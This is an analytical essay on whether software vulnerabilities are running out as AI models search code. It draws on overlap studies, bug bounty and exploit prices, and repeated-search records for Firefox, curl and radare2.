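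But the separate agents had instructions to look only in each project's core code, and the group found roughly half of its vulnerabilities elsewhere. Counting only the group's findings in the core, around 133, lowers the estimate to about 230 vulnerabilities in that part of the code. Both searches used Mythos Preview and would have missed many of the same flaws, so even this estimate covers only the flaws that model can find. An AI arbiter decided which of the group's findings were valid, so the count may also include mistakes.

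Researchers can also estimate the total number of exploitable flaws without comparing searches. Llansó and McNeil, in *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* (2018), multiplied a program's size by the rate at which programmers make mistakes and the share of those mistakes that are exploitable. An operating system with 50 million lines of code and 2.2 mistakes per thousand lines would have 1,100 exploitable flaws if 1% of the mistakes were exploitable.

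This method avoids the problem of easy flaws, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of defects are vulnerabilities. Llansó and McNeil cite a study of Firefox in which vulnerabilities made up 15% of known defects. Using that figure in their example would raise the total to 16,500.

### Overlap between AI searchers

All four rediscovery studies predate the AI searches of 2026. If shared tools cause collisions, AI should cause more of them, because thousands of people can now ask the same few models much the same question.

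Maintainers have begun to see separate searchers find the same flaw. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a message from a member of Red Hat's cryptography team, Lang describes several independent groups using language models and reporting the same flaw before its fix was public. Lang was supporting another participant's argument that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already publicly known. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg of curl writes that almost every security report to the project now shows signs of AI use, and that the project easily gets very detailed duplicates. He adds that attackers can find the same problems with the same tools.

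Companies that search with AI can also find the same flaw. Garrity writes in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, discovered a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also noticed several entries in Anthropic's public ledger with a fix dated earlier than the report. Another company may have found some of these flaws first, or the maintainers may have found them themselves.

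These cases show that AI searchers do find the same flaws, but not how often. In November 2026, Anthropic's ledger listed 1,654 of its 7,349 entries, or 23%, as duplicates, meaning findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If somebody else already knew of the flaw, Anthropic records that in other ways, for example by marking the entry as withdrawn. The 23% therefore covers only Anthropic's own repeats and can't be compared with the 12.7% from browsers and phones. Anthropic had already sent many of the repeats to maintainers as separate reports, and removing them was one reason its count of reported findings fell between October and November.

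Controlled experiments are more informative, though most of them measure something slightly different from real-world collisions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares the errors, none of them security flaws, that AI models found when reviewing the same work. Two sessions with the same model shared 52 to 62% of all the distinct errors that either session found, compared with 37 to 46% for sessions with different models. If two sessions each found 100 errors, a 41% overlap would mean about 58 in common. Switching models therefore reduced the overlap, but it was still substantial.

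AI searchers also seem to overlap with each other far more than with people. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025. Ten AI models then searched the code as it stood on that date. The best run found only 20.8% of the listed bugs, yet other models that checked samples of the findings judged about 85% to be real bugs. The models were mostly finding bugs that the maintainers had not fixed.

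Different models found a similar mix of bug types. When Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna several times, its runs overlapped with each other 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes (the median across bug types). They studied bugs of every kind, in only three programming languages, so the ratio for vulnerabilities may be different. If vulnerabilities follow the same pattern, fixing the ones people report will do little to stop attackers who use AI, and searching with AI would be a better way to find the ones those attackers are likely to find.

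Small models can often find the same vulnerabilities as a more elaborate system. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) gave ten small models the code containing 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had already found. The best model identified 65 of them in four attempts, and six of the ten identified at least 50. This was easier than a real search because the researchers told the models which files to examine, typically about 900 lines of code. The researchers work for AISLE. They counted a match only when a model identified the same fault in the same code, with the same cause and effect.

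Mixing models helped a little. Four attempts by the best model found 65 of the vulnerabilities, while one attempt by each of the four leading models found 68 on average. The models found some flaws much more often than others. When they also received a short briefing about the code, all ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities and missed another 11.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports similar unevenness across five identical scans. Claude reported 158 flaws that the security company Snyk's conventional scanner had also found, 134 of them in all five runs. Of 161 other findings by AI models, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 161 may have been false alarms, which would naturally vary more. But if many were real, two attackers using the same model would find mostly the same flaws among those a conventional scanner detects, and a different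 selection of the rest.

Overlap figures also depend on how finely a model divides up what it finds. *AI Models Differ in the Vulnerabilities They Find!*, a small test by Japan's AI Safety Institute, gave three models the same code and got 15, 13 and 13 findings. The model with 15 had more partly because it listed similar problems separately for each place they occurred. Two models that found the same flaws can appear to disagree unless someone matches their lists by underlying cause.

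High overlap helps defenders only after users have installed a fix, and it makes things worse until then. If a defender's model finds a flaw on Monday, an attacker using the same model might find it on Tuesday, while the maintainer is still reading the report. Coordinated disclosure assumes that nobody else will find the flaw during the private period, and Lang's duplicates suggest that this assumption is becoming less safe.

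### An attacker with a stronger model

Overlap between ordinary searchers is weak evidence of what a stronger one could find. Suppose a program has 300 flaws. Widely available models can find 200 of them, and only a more advanced model can find the other 100. Two teams using widely available models each find 100 flaws, 50 of them the same, and estimate a total of 200. After fixing 150, they conclude that three-quarters of the flaws are gone, though only half are.

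An attacker with an ordinary model who had found 40 flaws would lose about 30 of them to the teams' fixes. An attacker with the advanced model might have found the same 40 and another 40 that the teams could not find. That attacker would also lose about 30 but would have 50 left, including all 40 of the harder flaws. Running the ordinary models again would bring the teams closer to 200 fixes, but would not fix any of those 40.

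*HoF-Bench* provides a real example of such a gap. Ten small models, with four attempts each, all missed 11 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had found, even though they were told which files to read. Nine of the 11 were in the benchmark's C programs (OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server), which much internet traffic relies on. A defender who used only those small models would have fixed many flaws in web applications but left some in more widely shared code.

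The gap favours defenders if they get the advanced model first. In the example, they could then fix many of the 100 harder flaws before any attacker could find them, as well as most of the 200 easier ones. Their gain depends on how long their lead lasts, because any flaw they have found but not fixed will still be there when attackers get a model that can find it.

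## What bounties and exploit prices say about scarcity

Prices offer another way to judge how many flaws are left. Suppose a day of searching costs $1,000 and a program has 100 flaws, each with a 1% chance of turning up in a day's work. The first flaw costs about $1,000 to find. After the maintainers have fixed 90, the next takes about ten days and costs $10,000, and the last costs about $100,000. If the program had 10,000 flaws, each a hundred times harder to find, the first would still cost about $1,000, but after 90 fixes the next would cost only $1,009. Outsiders who look for flaws to earn money will stop if the bounty is less than the cost of the search, so if flaws were becoming scarce, software makers would have to raise their bounties steeply to keep getting new reports.

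Like capture-recapture, this inference is weaker when some flaws are easier to find than others, because the cost of finding one can rise while thousands of hard ones remain. Prices also depend on more than the cost of searching. Pesoli and colleagues list five influences: how useful the purchase is to the buyer, how scarce it is, how exclusive and dependable it has to be, how much legal risk the sale carries, and what substitutes exist. A change in price is good evidence about scarcity only if the other four stay about the same.

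### What bounties have bought

Netscape pioneered bounties in 1995. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid around $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid around $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Bounty hunters found roughly a quarter of the flaws listed in each browser's security notices, and they compared well on cost with full-time researchers.

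Both the sums and the number of reports have since grown. Google received 337 valid reports of distinct Chrome flaws in 2024 and paid 137 researchers $3.4 million (Google, 2025). Across all its products, it paid over $17 million in 2025, more than 40% above the year before (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*). Microsoft paid $17 million to 344 researchers in a year (Microsoft, 2025), for 1,469 eligible reports (Digitpatrox, *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*). The next year it paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports from 562 researchers (eSecurity Planet, *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, 2026).

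| Programme | Period | Paid | Bounties or valid reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Three years before the 2013 study | $580,000 | 501 | $1,200 |
| Firefox | Three years before the 2013 study | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Chrome | 2024 | $3.4 million | 337 | $10,100 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to June 2025 | $17 million | 1,469 | $11,600 |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to June 2026 | $20 million | 2,531 | $7,900 |

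The average Chrome reward rose almost ninefold, while the number of flaws reported each year doubled, from about 167 to 337. The comparison is rough, because some of the 337 valid reports may have earned nothing. If Chrome had been running out of flaws, Google would probably have got fewer per dollar each year, and eventually fewer in total. Programmers also kept adding code, and Google kept adding defences that make flaws harder to use. Its highest Chrome reward of 2024, $100,115, went to a researcher who found a way around one of those defences.

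Microsoft's average bounty per report fell by about a third in a year, while the number of reports rose by 72%. Average earnings per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $35,000, even though researchers each submitted slightly more eligible reports. Falling prices and rising volume suggest a growing supply. AI had made searching easier, and eSecurity Planet describes a dramatic rise in AI-driven reports in the second half of the year. Microsoft had also begun to accept flaws in open-source and other outside code that its products use, which may have given researchers new flaws that were easy to find. The totals don't show how much each change contributed, but neither change suggests that flaws were running out.

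Maillart and colleagues, in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same bounty programme falls quickly, and that rewards can hardly rise fast enough to compensate. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy flaws remain. Newcomers to the old programme find flaws that earlier searchers missed, because they bring different skills, so one researcher's diminishing returns are poor evidence that few flaws remain.

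Browser records also show the value of having different people search for flaws. In data collected by Atefi and colleagues, outsiders sent 48% of Chromium's valid security reports and 30% of Firefox's, and the kinds of flaws they found differed significantly from those found by the browsers' own staff. A new AI model may, like a crowd of newcomers, find more flaws in a program that seemed to have few left.

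### What an exploit's price includes

Companies pay the most for complete, working attacks. In 2026 Google offered up to $1.5 million for an exploit chain that takes over a Pixel phone and its security chip without any action by the user, and that keeps its access (persistence). Without persistence, the same chain earns at most $750,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Half the maximum price therefore depends on persistence, not on how many flaws the phone contains.

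Secrecy can matter even more. A complete Chrome exploit chain earns up to $250,000 from Google, according to TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million*. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, advertised up to $3 million for Chrome, up to $5 million for Android and $5 million to $7 million for iPhones. Google fixes the flaws it pays for, while Crowdfense's customers pay for exclusive access that may last for years. The offers may also require different levels of reliability, so secrecy may not explain all of the twelvefold difference for Chrome. These are also advertised prices, and what buyers actually pay is mostly private.

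Better defences raise exploit prices even when flaws are plentiful. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the exploit trade who attribute rising prices to the growing complexity of attacks and the time they take. A phone could contain thousands of flaws and still command a price in the millions for an exploit if very few of those flaws let an attacker past its defences. A low price doesn't show that exploits are common either, because an attacker who can buy a stolen password cheaply won't pay much for an exploit that opens the same system, however rare it is.

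Demand for flaws varies between products of the same company. In June 2025, Google held an event for bug hunters on its cloud services and paid $1.6 million for 130 reports, or about $12,300 each. At an event in Las Vegas that August, it paid $380,000 for 77 reports, or about $4,900 each. Google may have paid more for cloud flaws because they expose more customers, so the difference doesn't show that they were two and a half times as scarce.

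Researchers also weigh a bounty against their other options. Selling to a broker may pay more but carries legal and ethical risks, and a skilled person can take a salaried job instead. Some researchers publish their exploits. A bug hunter called Nightmare Eclipse publicly released zero-day exploits for Microsoft products, alleging that the company had mishandled reports and withheld payments.

Google's 2026 price changes are more informative than its totals because they distinguish between kinds of work. Google raised its top Android reward, but Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes its announcement of lower rewards and bonuses for some Android and Chrome reports. TechRadar describes the cuts as falling on flaws that AI can find. Google evidently expects simple findings to be plentiful and dependable exploit chains to remain scarce, though this is one large buyer's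 forecast and doesn't measure how many flaws exist.

### The cost of finding and the cost of exploiting

Before the recent advances in AI, turning a flaw into an exploit took skilled people weeks. Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's researchers needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a suitable flaw. This figure excludes the months a team may spend without finding a suitable flaw. It also excludes failed attempts, because the collection contained only finished exploits.

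At an assumed $1,000 a day, 22 days of work would cost $22,000, less than 1% of Crowdfense's top price for Chrome. The rest of the price has to cover failures, the several exploits a chain may need, secrecy, and the seller's profit.

AI companies have published some costs for both kinds of work. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, which Pesoli and colleagues take to mean 24 to 48, giving an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding. The run that found the best-known OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The total also leaves out the cost of checking the findings, and Anthropic did not say how many were confirmed vulnerabilities.

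Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox measured finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them separately. Over two weeks, its Claude Opus 4.6 model scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Several hundred attempts to build exploits then cost about $4,000 and produced two that worked, or about $2,000 each. Both were crude and ran only in a test version of the browser with some security features removed. Firefox's normal defences would have stopped them, so they are very different from the exploit chains that Google and Crowdfense buy.

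Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, was much better at this work. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models nearly equal, but several of their comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

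Many of the tests make exploitation easier than it is in practice. ExploitGym, one of the largest, gives a model the description of a known flaw and switches off standard defences, while ExploitBench leaves them on. Mythos Preview made a big advance on both, which is good evidence of greater skill at exploiting known flaws but doesn't establish the price of a reliable attack on a real target.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using the model to secure their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. It was clearer that Mythos Preview raised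 fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better, which saves human time.

Epoch AI's other evidence was the single curl flaw that Mythos Preview found in May. The flaw was minor, the scan also produced four false positives, and the maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had found whatever Mythos Preview could find. That now looks doubtful, because the community search that followed turned up the 18 flaws fixed in June, and in September Anthropic's scanning service found one that the maintainers rated among the worst in years. The first scan had evidently missed a good deal, perhaps because of how Anthropic ran it rather than the model's limits.

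### When finding becomes cheap

Pesoli and colleagues argue that when discovery becomes cheap, the work that follows becomes the scarce part. They split the cost of a search into five parts: producing candidate findings, checking them, showing what harm they could do, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing those fixes. The cost per vulnerability is the total divided by the number of real vulnerabilities. If the last four parts make up most of the total, producing candidates more cheaply lowers the cost per vulnerability only a little.

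Suppose that a search like the one in Firefox produces 112 reports for $10,000 in computing, and that labor costs $150 an hour. If checking takes an hour per report, it costs $16,800. If preparing, reviewing and releasing a fix takes ten hours for each of the 22 real vulnerabilities, that costs another $33,000. Each fixed vulnerability then costs about $2,700, or about $2,300 if the computing is free. Ten times as many reports of the same quality would need ten times as many hours from people who know the code, and such people are hard to find at short notice.

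The hours in this example are invented, and Pesoli and colleagues had no measurements of them either. They put the cost of checking the 112 reports at $5,600 to $56,000. Even this wide range shows that human checking can easily cost as much as the AI search. They also accept that better AI could speed up the later stages.

Their argument is about defenders, however. An attacker needs flaws that work, and he can test them on his own copy of the software. He doesn't need a maintainer to accept a report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, or release it. A model that builds exploits well also does much of the checking, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. If flaws become easy to find, defenders may therefore have a backlog of flaws to fix, while attackers have a much shorter backlog to test.

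### Curl's bounty

A bounty gives useful information when reports take effort. If a bounty pays $500 and a report takes $400 worth of work, a researcher motivated by money will send it only when the chance of acceptance is above 80%. If an AI can write a plausible report for 50 cents, one chance in a thousand is enough. Maintainers then receive hundreds of bad reports for each good one, and a rise in reports no longer shows that anyone has found more flaws.

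Curl faced this problem in 2025, when poor AI-written reports flooded its bounty programme. The maintainers closed the programme on 1 February 2026, and by late that month the number of reports had fallen substantially, according to Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026). But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for bounties and security reports, to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether the senders hadn't found the new address yet. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

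The reports resumed, and their quality improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg writes that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the maintainers confirmed 15 to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In 2026, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, compared with 167 in its entire history up to July 2025.

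It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the money, because AI models improved over the same months. Programmes that still paid continued to struggle. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October Google stopped accepting reports about its own products in its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). These problems fit the idea that rewards attract junk reports, though the programmes differ from curl's in size and scope.

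Curl now pays nothing and receives more real vulnerabilities than ever, which suggests that minor flaws, at least, were never scarce. But the lack of a bounty doesn't show what those flaws cost to find, because some people search for credit or experience, and AI companies search partly to show what their models can do. Stenberg's blog, where *Scrutinize our assessments* appears, describes one example, the serious flaw of September, which an Anthropic employee reported with a detailed, reproducible demonstration. Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines, so curl's records contain no price for the search.

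## Whether repeated searching runs out of flaws

The benefit of fixing a flaw depends on how many others an attacker could use instead. In 2014 Bruce Schneier, a security writer who later worked with Herr on the rediscovery study, asked whether software vulnerabilities are *sparse* or *dense*. Dan Geer, then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, an investment fund linked to the American intelligence agencies, took up the question in a speech that August. Geer argued that each fix noticeably lowers the number of flaws left if they are sparse, but hardly matters if they are dense, in which case the effort of finding the flaw was wasted. He wanted the American government to outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and then publish them all, a plan that could work only if flaws were sparse.

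Whether repeated searching runs out of flaws depends on who is searching, just as exploitable slack does. An answer therefore has to specify the kind of search and how quickly that search runs out of flaws.

### How the counts should behave

Suppose an AI model can find 1,000 of the flaws in a program, a yearly search finds 30% of those still present, and the maintainers fix every flaw it finds. If nobody otherwise changes the code, the first three searches find 300, 210 and 147 flaws. The rate of decline gives an estimate of the original total. When two equally thorough searches in a row find *a* flaws and then *b*, the estimate is *a*² / (*a* − *b*), here 300² / 90, or 1,000. Like capture-recapture, this method underestimates the total when some flaws are much harder to find than others.

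In practice, programmers keep changing the code. If they add 60 findable flaws a year, the searches find 300, then 228, then 178, and eventually level off at 60. At that point each search starts with 200 flaws in the code and leaves 140. A steady count can therefore mean most of the old flaws are gone and the search is only keeping up with new ones. It can also mean the program has so many old flaws that fixing a few hundred makes no visible difference. The ages of the flaws help tell these cases apart, because in the second case very old ones keep turning up.

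All this assumes that the search stays the same. A better model can find flaws that the earlier one missed, so the count may jump even while the flaws that the earlier model could find are running out. A better *harness*, the software that directs a model to parts of the code and lets it check possible flaws, can have the same effect, and so can more computing power. The count also changes, even with the same code, if maintainers change what they accept as a vulnerability. In 2026 several of these usually changed at once.

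A surge in discoveries is therefore hard to interpret. In *AI Vulnerability Finding*, Schneier (2026) endorsed in November a social-media comment that people had found, in a single month, 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded. A much better searcher would produce such a surge whether flaws were sparse or dense. Second and third searches of the same code are more informative.

### Two studies from the 2000s

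Rescorla looked for depletion because his view of disclosure depended on whether it occurred. Publishing a flaw brings on a wave of attacks, and he called the damage from that wave *C*pub. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker also finds the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. The attacker's private use then adds further damage, *C*priv, before the public wave begins. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if *p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) is greater than *C*pub. If private use would do half as much damage as the public wave, *p* has to be above two-thirds. When a program has so many flaws that fixing them doesn't slow discovery, *p* for any one of them must be small.

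Rescorla took his data from the May 2003 version of a US government catalogue. In the first test, he followed single versions of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Each version had a fixed stock of flaws at release, so if that stock was being depleted, discoveries should have fallen each quarter. None of the four showed a statistically significant decline, and the trend for Windows sloped slightly upwards. The best-fitting curve for Solaris implied that discoveries would halve about every eight years, but the data were also consistent with no decline. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries.

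These results are consistent with flaws being dense but don't establish this. The tests covered only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, too few to reveal a slow decline. The number of people searching may also have grown, which would have kept discoveries steady while each flaw became harder to find. But errors in the catalogue tended to make flaws look younger than they were, which should have exaggerated any depletion.

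In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied one operating system, OpenBSD, over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, and found that reports of flaws present at the start became significantly less frequent. They used the history of the source code to work out when each flaw had entered. These older flaws made up 62% of all those reported during the study. The decline was slow, with these flaws having a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers audit their code unusually thoroughly, so other software may have improved less.

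The decline also applied only to flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. Two decades later, Mythos Preview produced its several dozen candidate findings in OpenBSD. If many of them were real, OpenBSD still held many flaws that a new method could find, even though the older methods had been finding fewer.

### Firefox

The longest monthly record of AI searching comes from Firefox. Willison, a software developer, transcribed the figures from a chart that Mozilla published in May 2026. The chart covers security fixes from all sources and of all severities. The last row of the table is from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report.

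| Period | Security flaws fixed | Average per two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 258 | 10 |
| January 2026 | 25 | 11 |
| February 2026 | 61 | 31 |
| March 2026 | 76 | 34 |
| April 2026 | 423 | 197 |
| Firefox 159, released 27 October 2026 | 167 | 167 |

The rise began after Anthropic's two-week search with Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search started in the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs websites' programs, and then spread to other areas. The search found 14 high-severity vulnerabilities, equal to almost a fifth of the number Mozilla fixed in 2025.

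Mozilla then built a harness on top of its existing fuzzing system. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla's engineers first ran the harness with the same model, Opus 4.6. They asked it to look for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox handles content from websites. It found many more flaws. Since the model hadn't changed, the increase came from the new method, the new target and any extra computing Mozilla used.

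Next, the engineers replaced Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview. Of the 423 flaws fixed in April, 271 were Mythos Preview findings fixed in Firefox 150, and 41 were reported by outsiders. The other 111 were split about equally among Mythos Preview findings fixed in other releases, findings by other models in the same harness, and findings from other techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for roughly 308 of April's fixes, and other models in the harness for about 37.

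This is fairly good evidence that the better model mattered, because both groups of models used the same harness. But the eight-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference, because Opus 4.6 had already found many of the flaws within its reach by April. Mozilla also didn't publish how much computing it spent on each model.

The rise in April came mostly from searching old code in a new way. Newly written code can't explain much of it, because Firefox's programmers did not start making twenty times as many mistakes, and the examples Mozilla released include one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20. A looser threshold is also an unlikely explanation, since Mozilla described its severity ratings as a standing policy.

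A second search with the same model would show whether that stock was running out. The monthly chart stops at April, so there is less evidence for later months. By October, Mozilla was releasing a new version every two weeks, and the October release fixed 167 flaws. That rate is about 15% below April's average and almost 17 times the rate in 2025. One release may be unusual, so the drop could be chance. The figure also leaves out any flaws that Mozilla fixed in smaller updates between the main versions.

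Mozilla used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under one CVE identifier, so three identifiers in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that each such bug now gets its own advisory. Comparing CVE totals would therefore make Firefox look much worse in October than in April. The table uses April's bug count instead, which avoids most of this problem.

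The number of fixes also depends on how fast engineers can work. If a search finds 1,000 flaws and the team can fix 170 per release, the number of fixes will stay at 170 for five releases, even if the search has already found everything it can. Firefox's engineers were spending 27% of their effort on security fixes in late November, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). The work had not died down, but some of it may have been a backlog from earlier searches.

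Other searchers were still finding new flaws. OpenAI announced in November that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 154* (2026), the advisory for August's release, credits an OpenAI researcher with high-severity flaws in two parts of the JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had searched that engine first, in February, and one of the Mythos Preview findings that Mozilla made public was also in it. Some of the August flaws may have been in newer code. Two rounds of AI searching had missed any that were older, even though the engine is one of the most closely examined parts of the browser.

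### Curl

Curl should be easier to exhaust than a browser, because its source code has only about 176,000 lines and people had already searched it heavily. Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and the posts published with it report that, as of May, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought it natural that the earlier tools had found more, because there were more bugs left to find and they were easier, and he wrote that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find.

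By the end of May, the maintainers already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. If depletion had continued, there should have been few by then.

| Period | Length | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the June release | Normally 8 weeks | 18 fixed |
| June to early September | 10 weeks | 9 fixed |
| Early September to 14 October | 6 weeks | 22 fixed |
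| Mid-October to November | About 5 weeks | About 14 confirmed |

The figures for September and October come from Stenberg (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and the posts around it. The last row is an estimate. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about 67 of which it had published by mid-October.

Fixes fell sharply to nine in September's release, but the maintainers had refused all vulnerability reports during July to take a break, and Stenberg expected a backlog when they resumed. The two periods after June are therefore best taken together. They had 31 vulnerabilities in 16 weeks, or 1.9 a week, compared with about 2.3 a week before the June release and about 2.8 after mid-October. The counts are too small to show a trend, but they give no sign that curl was running out of flaws.

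A few searchers found a large share of curl's published vulnerabilities. AISLE alone has found 35, more than any other group or person. According to the title of its announcement, a single audit found 24 of them, and 18 of those were published on the day of the announcement. Stenberg linked to the announcement around the time of the October release. If those 18 were among October's 22, the high count reflected one company's audit more than a general rise in discoveries.

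It is hard to tell whether better models or better methods contributed more to the later findings. Somebody outside the project ran the first Mythos Preview scan, a single analysis, and sent it to the maintainers. In September Anthropic's new scanning service found the serious flaw in curl's handling of HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, and in November it produced 45 more reports. *curl on OSS-Scanner* notes that Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the service uses. If it is still Mythos Preview, the improvement must have come from the harness or from more computing. The June flaws came from a community effort, in which different people and tools probably searched in different ways.

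Old flaws must have supplied a large part of curl's 2026 total. The typical curl vulnerability is still many years old when someone reports it, and one reported in June dated from 2001. Some of the flaws are certainly new, since curl's programmers merge about eleven changes a day, but the maintainers use AI tools to review proposed changes, which stops some mistakes from entering the code.

The threshold for classing a flaw as a vulnerability also changed. Under their stricter rule for low-severity flaws, the maintainers classed 80% of the scanner's November findings as ordinary bugs, compared with an average of about 43% of reports earlier in 2026. Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 were real faults in a program that people had been searching intensively all year, but only five were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Counting only those five could give the false impression that the program was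 running out of flaws.

Announcing and fixing one flaw can also lead people to several others within weeks. Stenberg describes an "army" of researchers who give each newly announced curl vulnerability to their AI models and ask them to find similar mistakes or gaps in the fix. These clusters of discoveries make the count rise faster for a while, but they may also use up the related flaws sooner.

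### Radare2

Radare2 is a free toolkit for examining compiled programs, with more than a million lines of code. One hobbyist, who writes as pancake, does most of the maintenance. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), he writes that he had early access to an OpenAI security service and fixed every bug it found early in the year. In the autumn he enrolled the project in Anthropic's scanning service and received 372 reports two weeks later.

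Each report came with a way to reproduce the problem, and pancake spotted no false positives in the batch. The flaws ranged from crashes to escapes from the program's own sandbox. While fixing them, he had AI agents extract the pattern behind each mistake and look for it elsewhere. Following up on one report could reveal four more bugs. The 372 reports grew into about 1,500 findings, though this number includes duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

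The increase from 372 to 1,500 had little to do with Anthropic's model. Pancake used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Astra and a cheaper DeepSeek model, and his main addition was a different method, which started from a known flaw and looked for related ones. The earlier increase, from the OpenAI search to the 372 reports, is harder to explain. Pancake credits both Anthropic's model and its harness, which builds radare2 with special error-checking, runs it and verifies each finding. He thinks his own prompt helped too. He doesn't say how much computing either search used, and some of the flaws may have entered the code between the two searches.

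Most of the contrast between radare2's 372 reports and curl's five confirmed vulnerabilities comes from the size of the code and from what the maintainers count. The same service reported about one suspected vulnerability per 2,700 lines of radare2 and one per 4,100 lines of curl. If radare2's maintainer had accepted only 11% of his reports as vulnerabilities, as curl's did, he would have confirmed about 41. Curl's years of auditing probably explain some of the remaining difference, and its stricter review may have left it with less serious flaws.

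Pancake fixed everything the first search found, but a different search found hundreds more flaws within months. As with curl's first Mythos Preview scan, many flaws could remain after one search had nothing more to report.

### Whether severity falls

Repeated searches could be using up the serious flaws even if each search finds as many flaws as the last. Serious flaws would run out first if they were easier to find or if searchers concentrated on them, and more of the flaws found later would then be trivial.

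Firefox shows no such shift in severity. Of the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found, 14 (64%) were high-severity. Mozilla gave the same rating to 180 (66%) of the 271 that Mythos Preview found. Of the 167 flaws from all sources that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159, 108 (65%) were high-severity.

| Firefox flaws | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 found by Mythos Preview, fixed in April | 66% | 30% | 4% |
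| 167 from all sources, fixed in late October | 65% | 31% | 4% |

The steady mix of serious and minor flaws could mean that serious flaws remain plentiful, or that searches are removing both kinds at the same rate, in which case the mix would stay the same until almost none were left. Either way, October's large count did not consist mainly of minor flaws.

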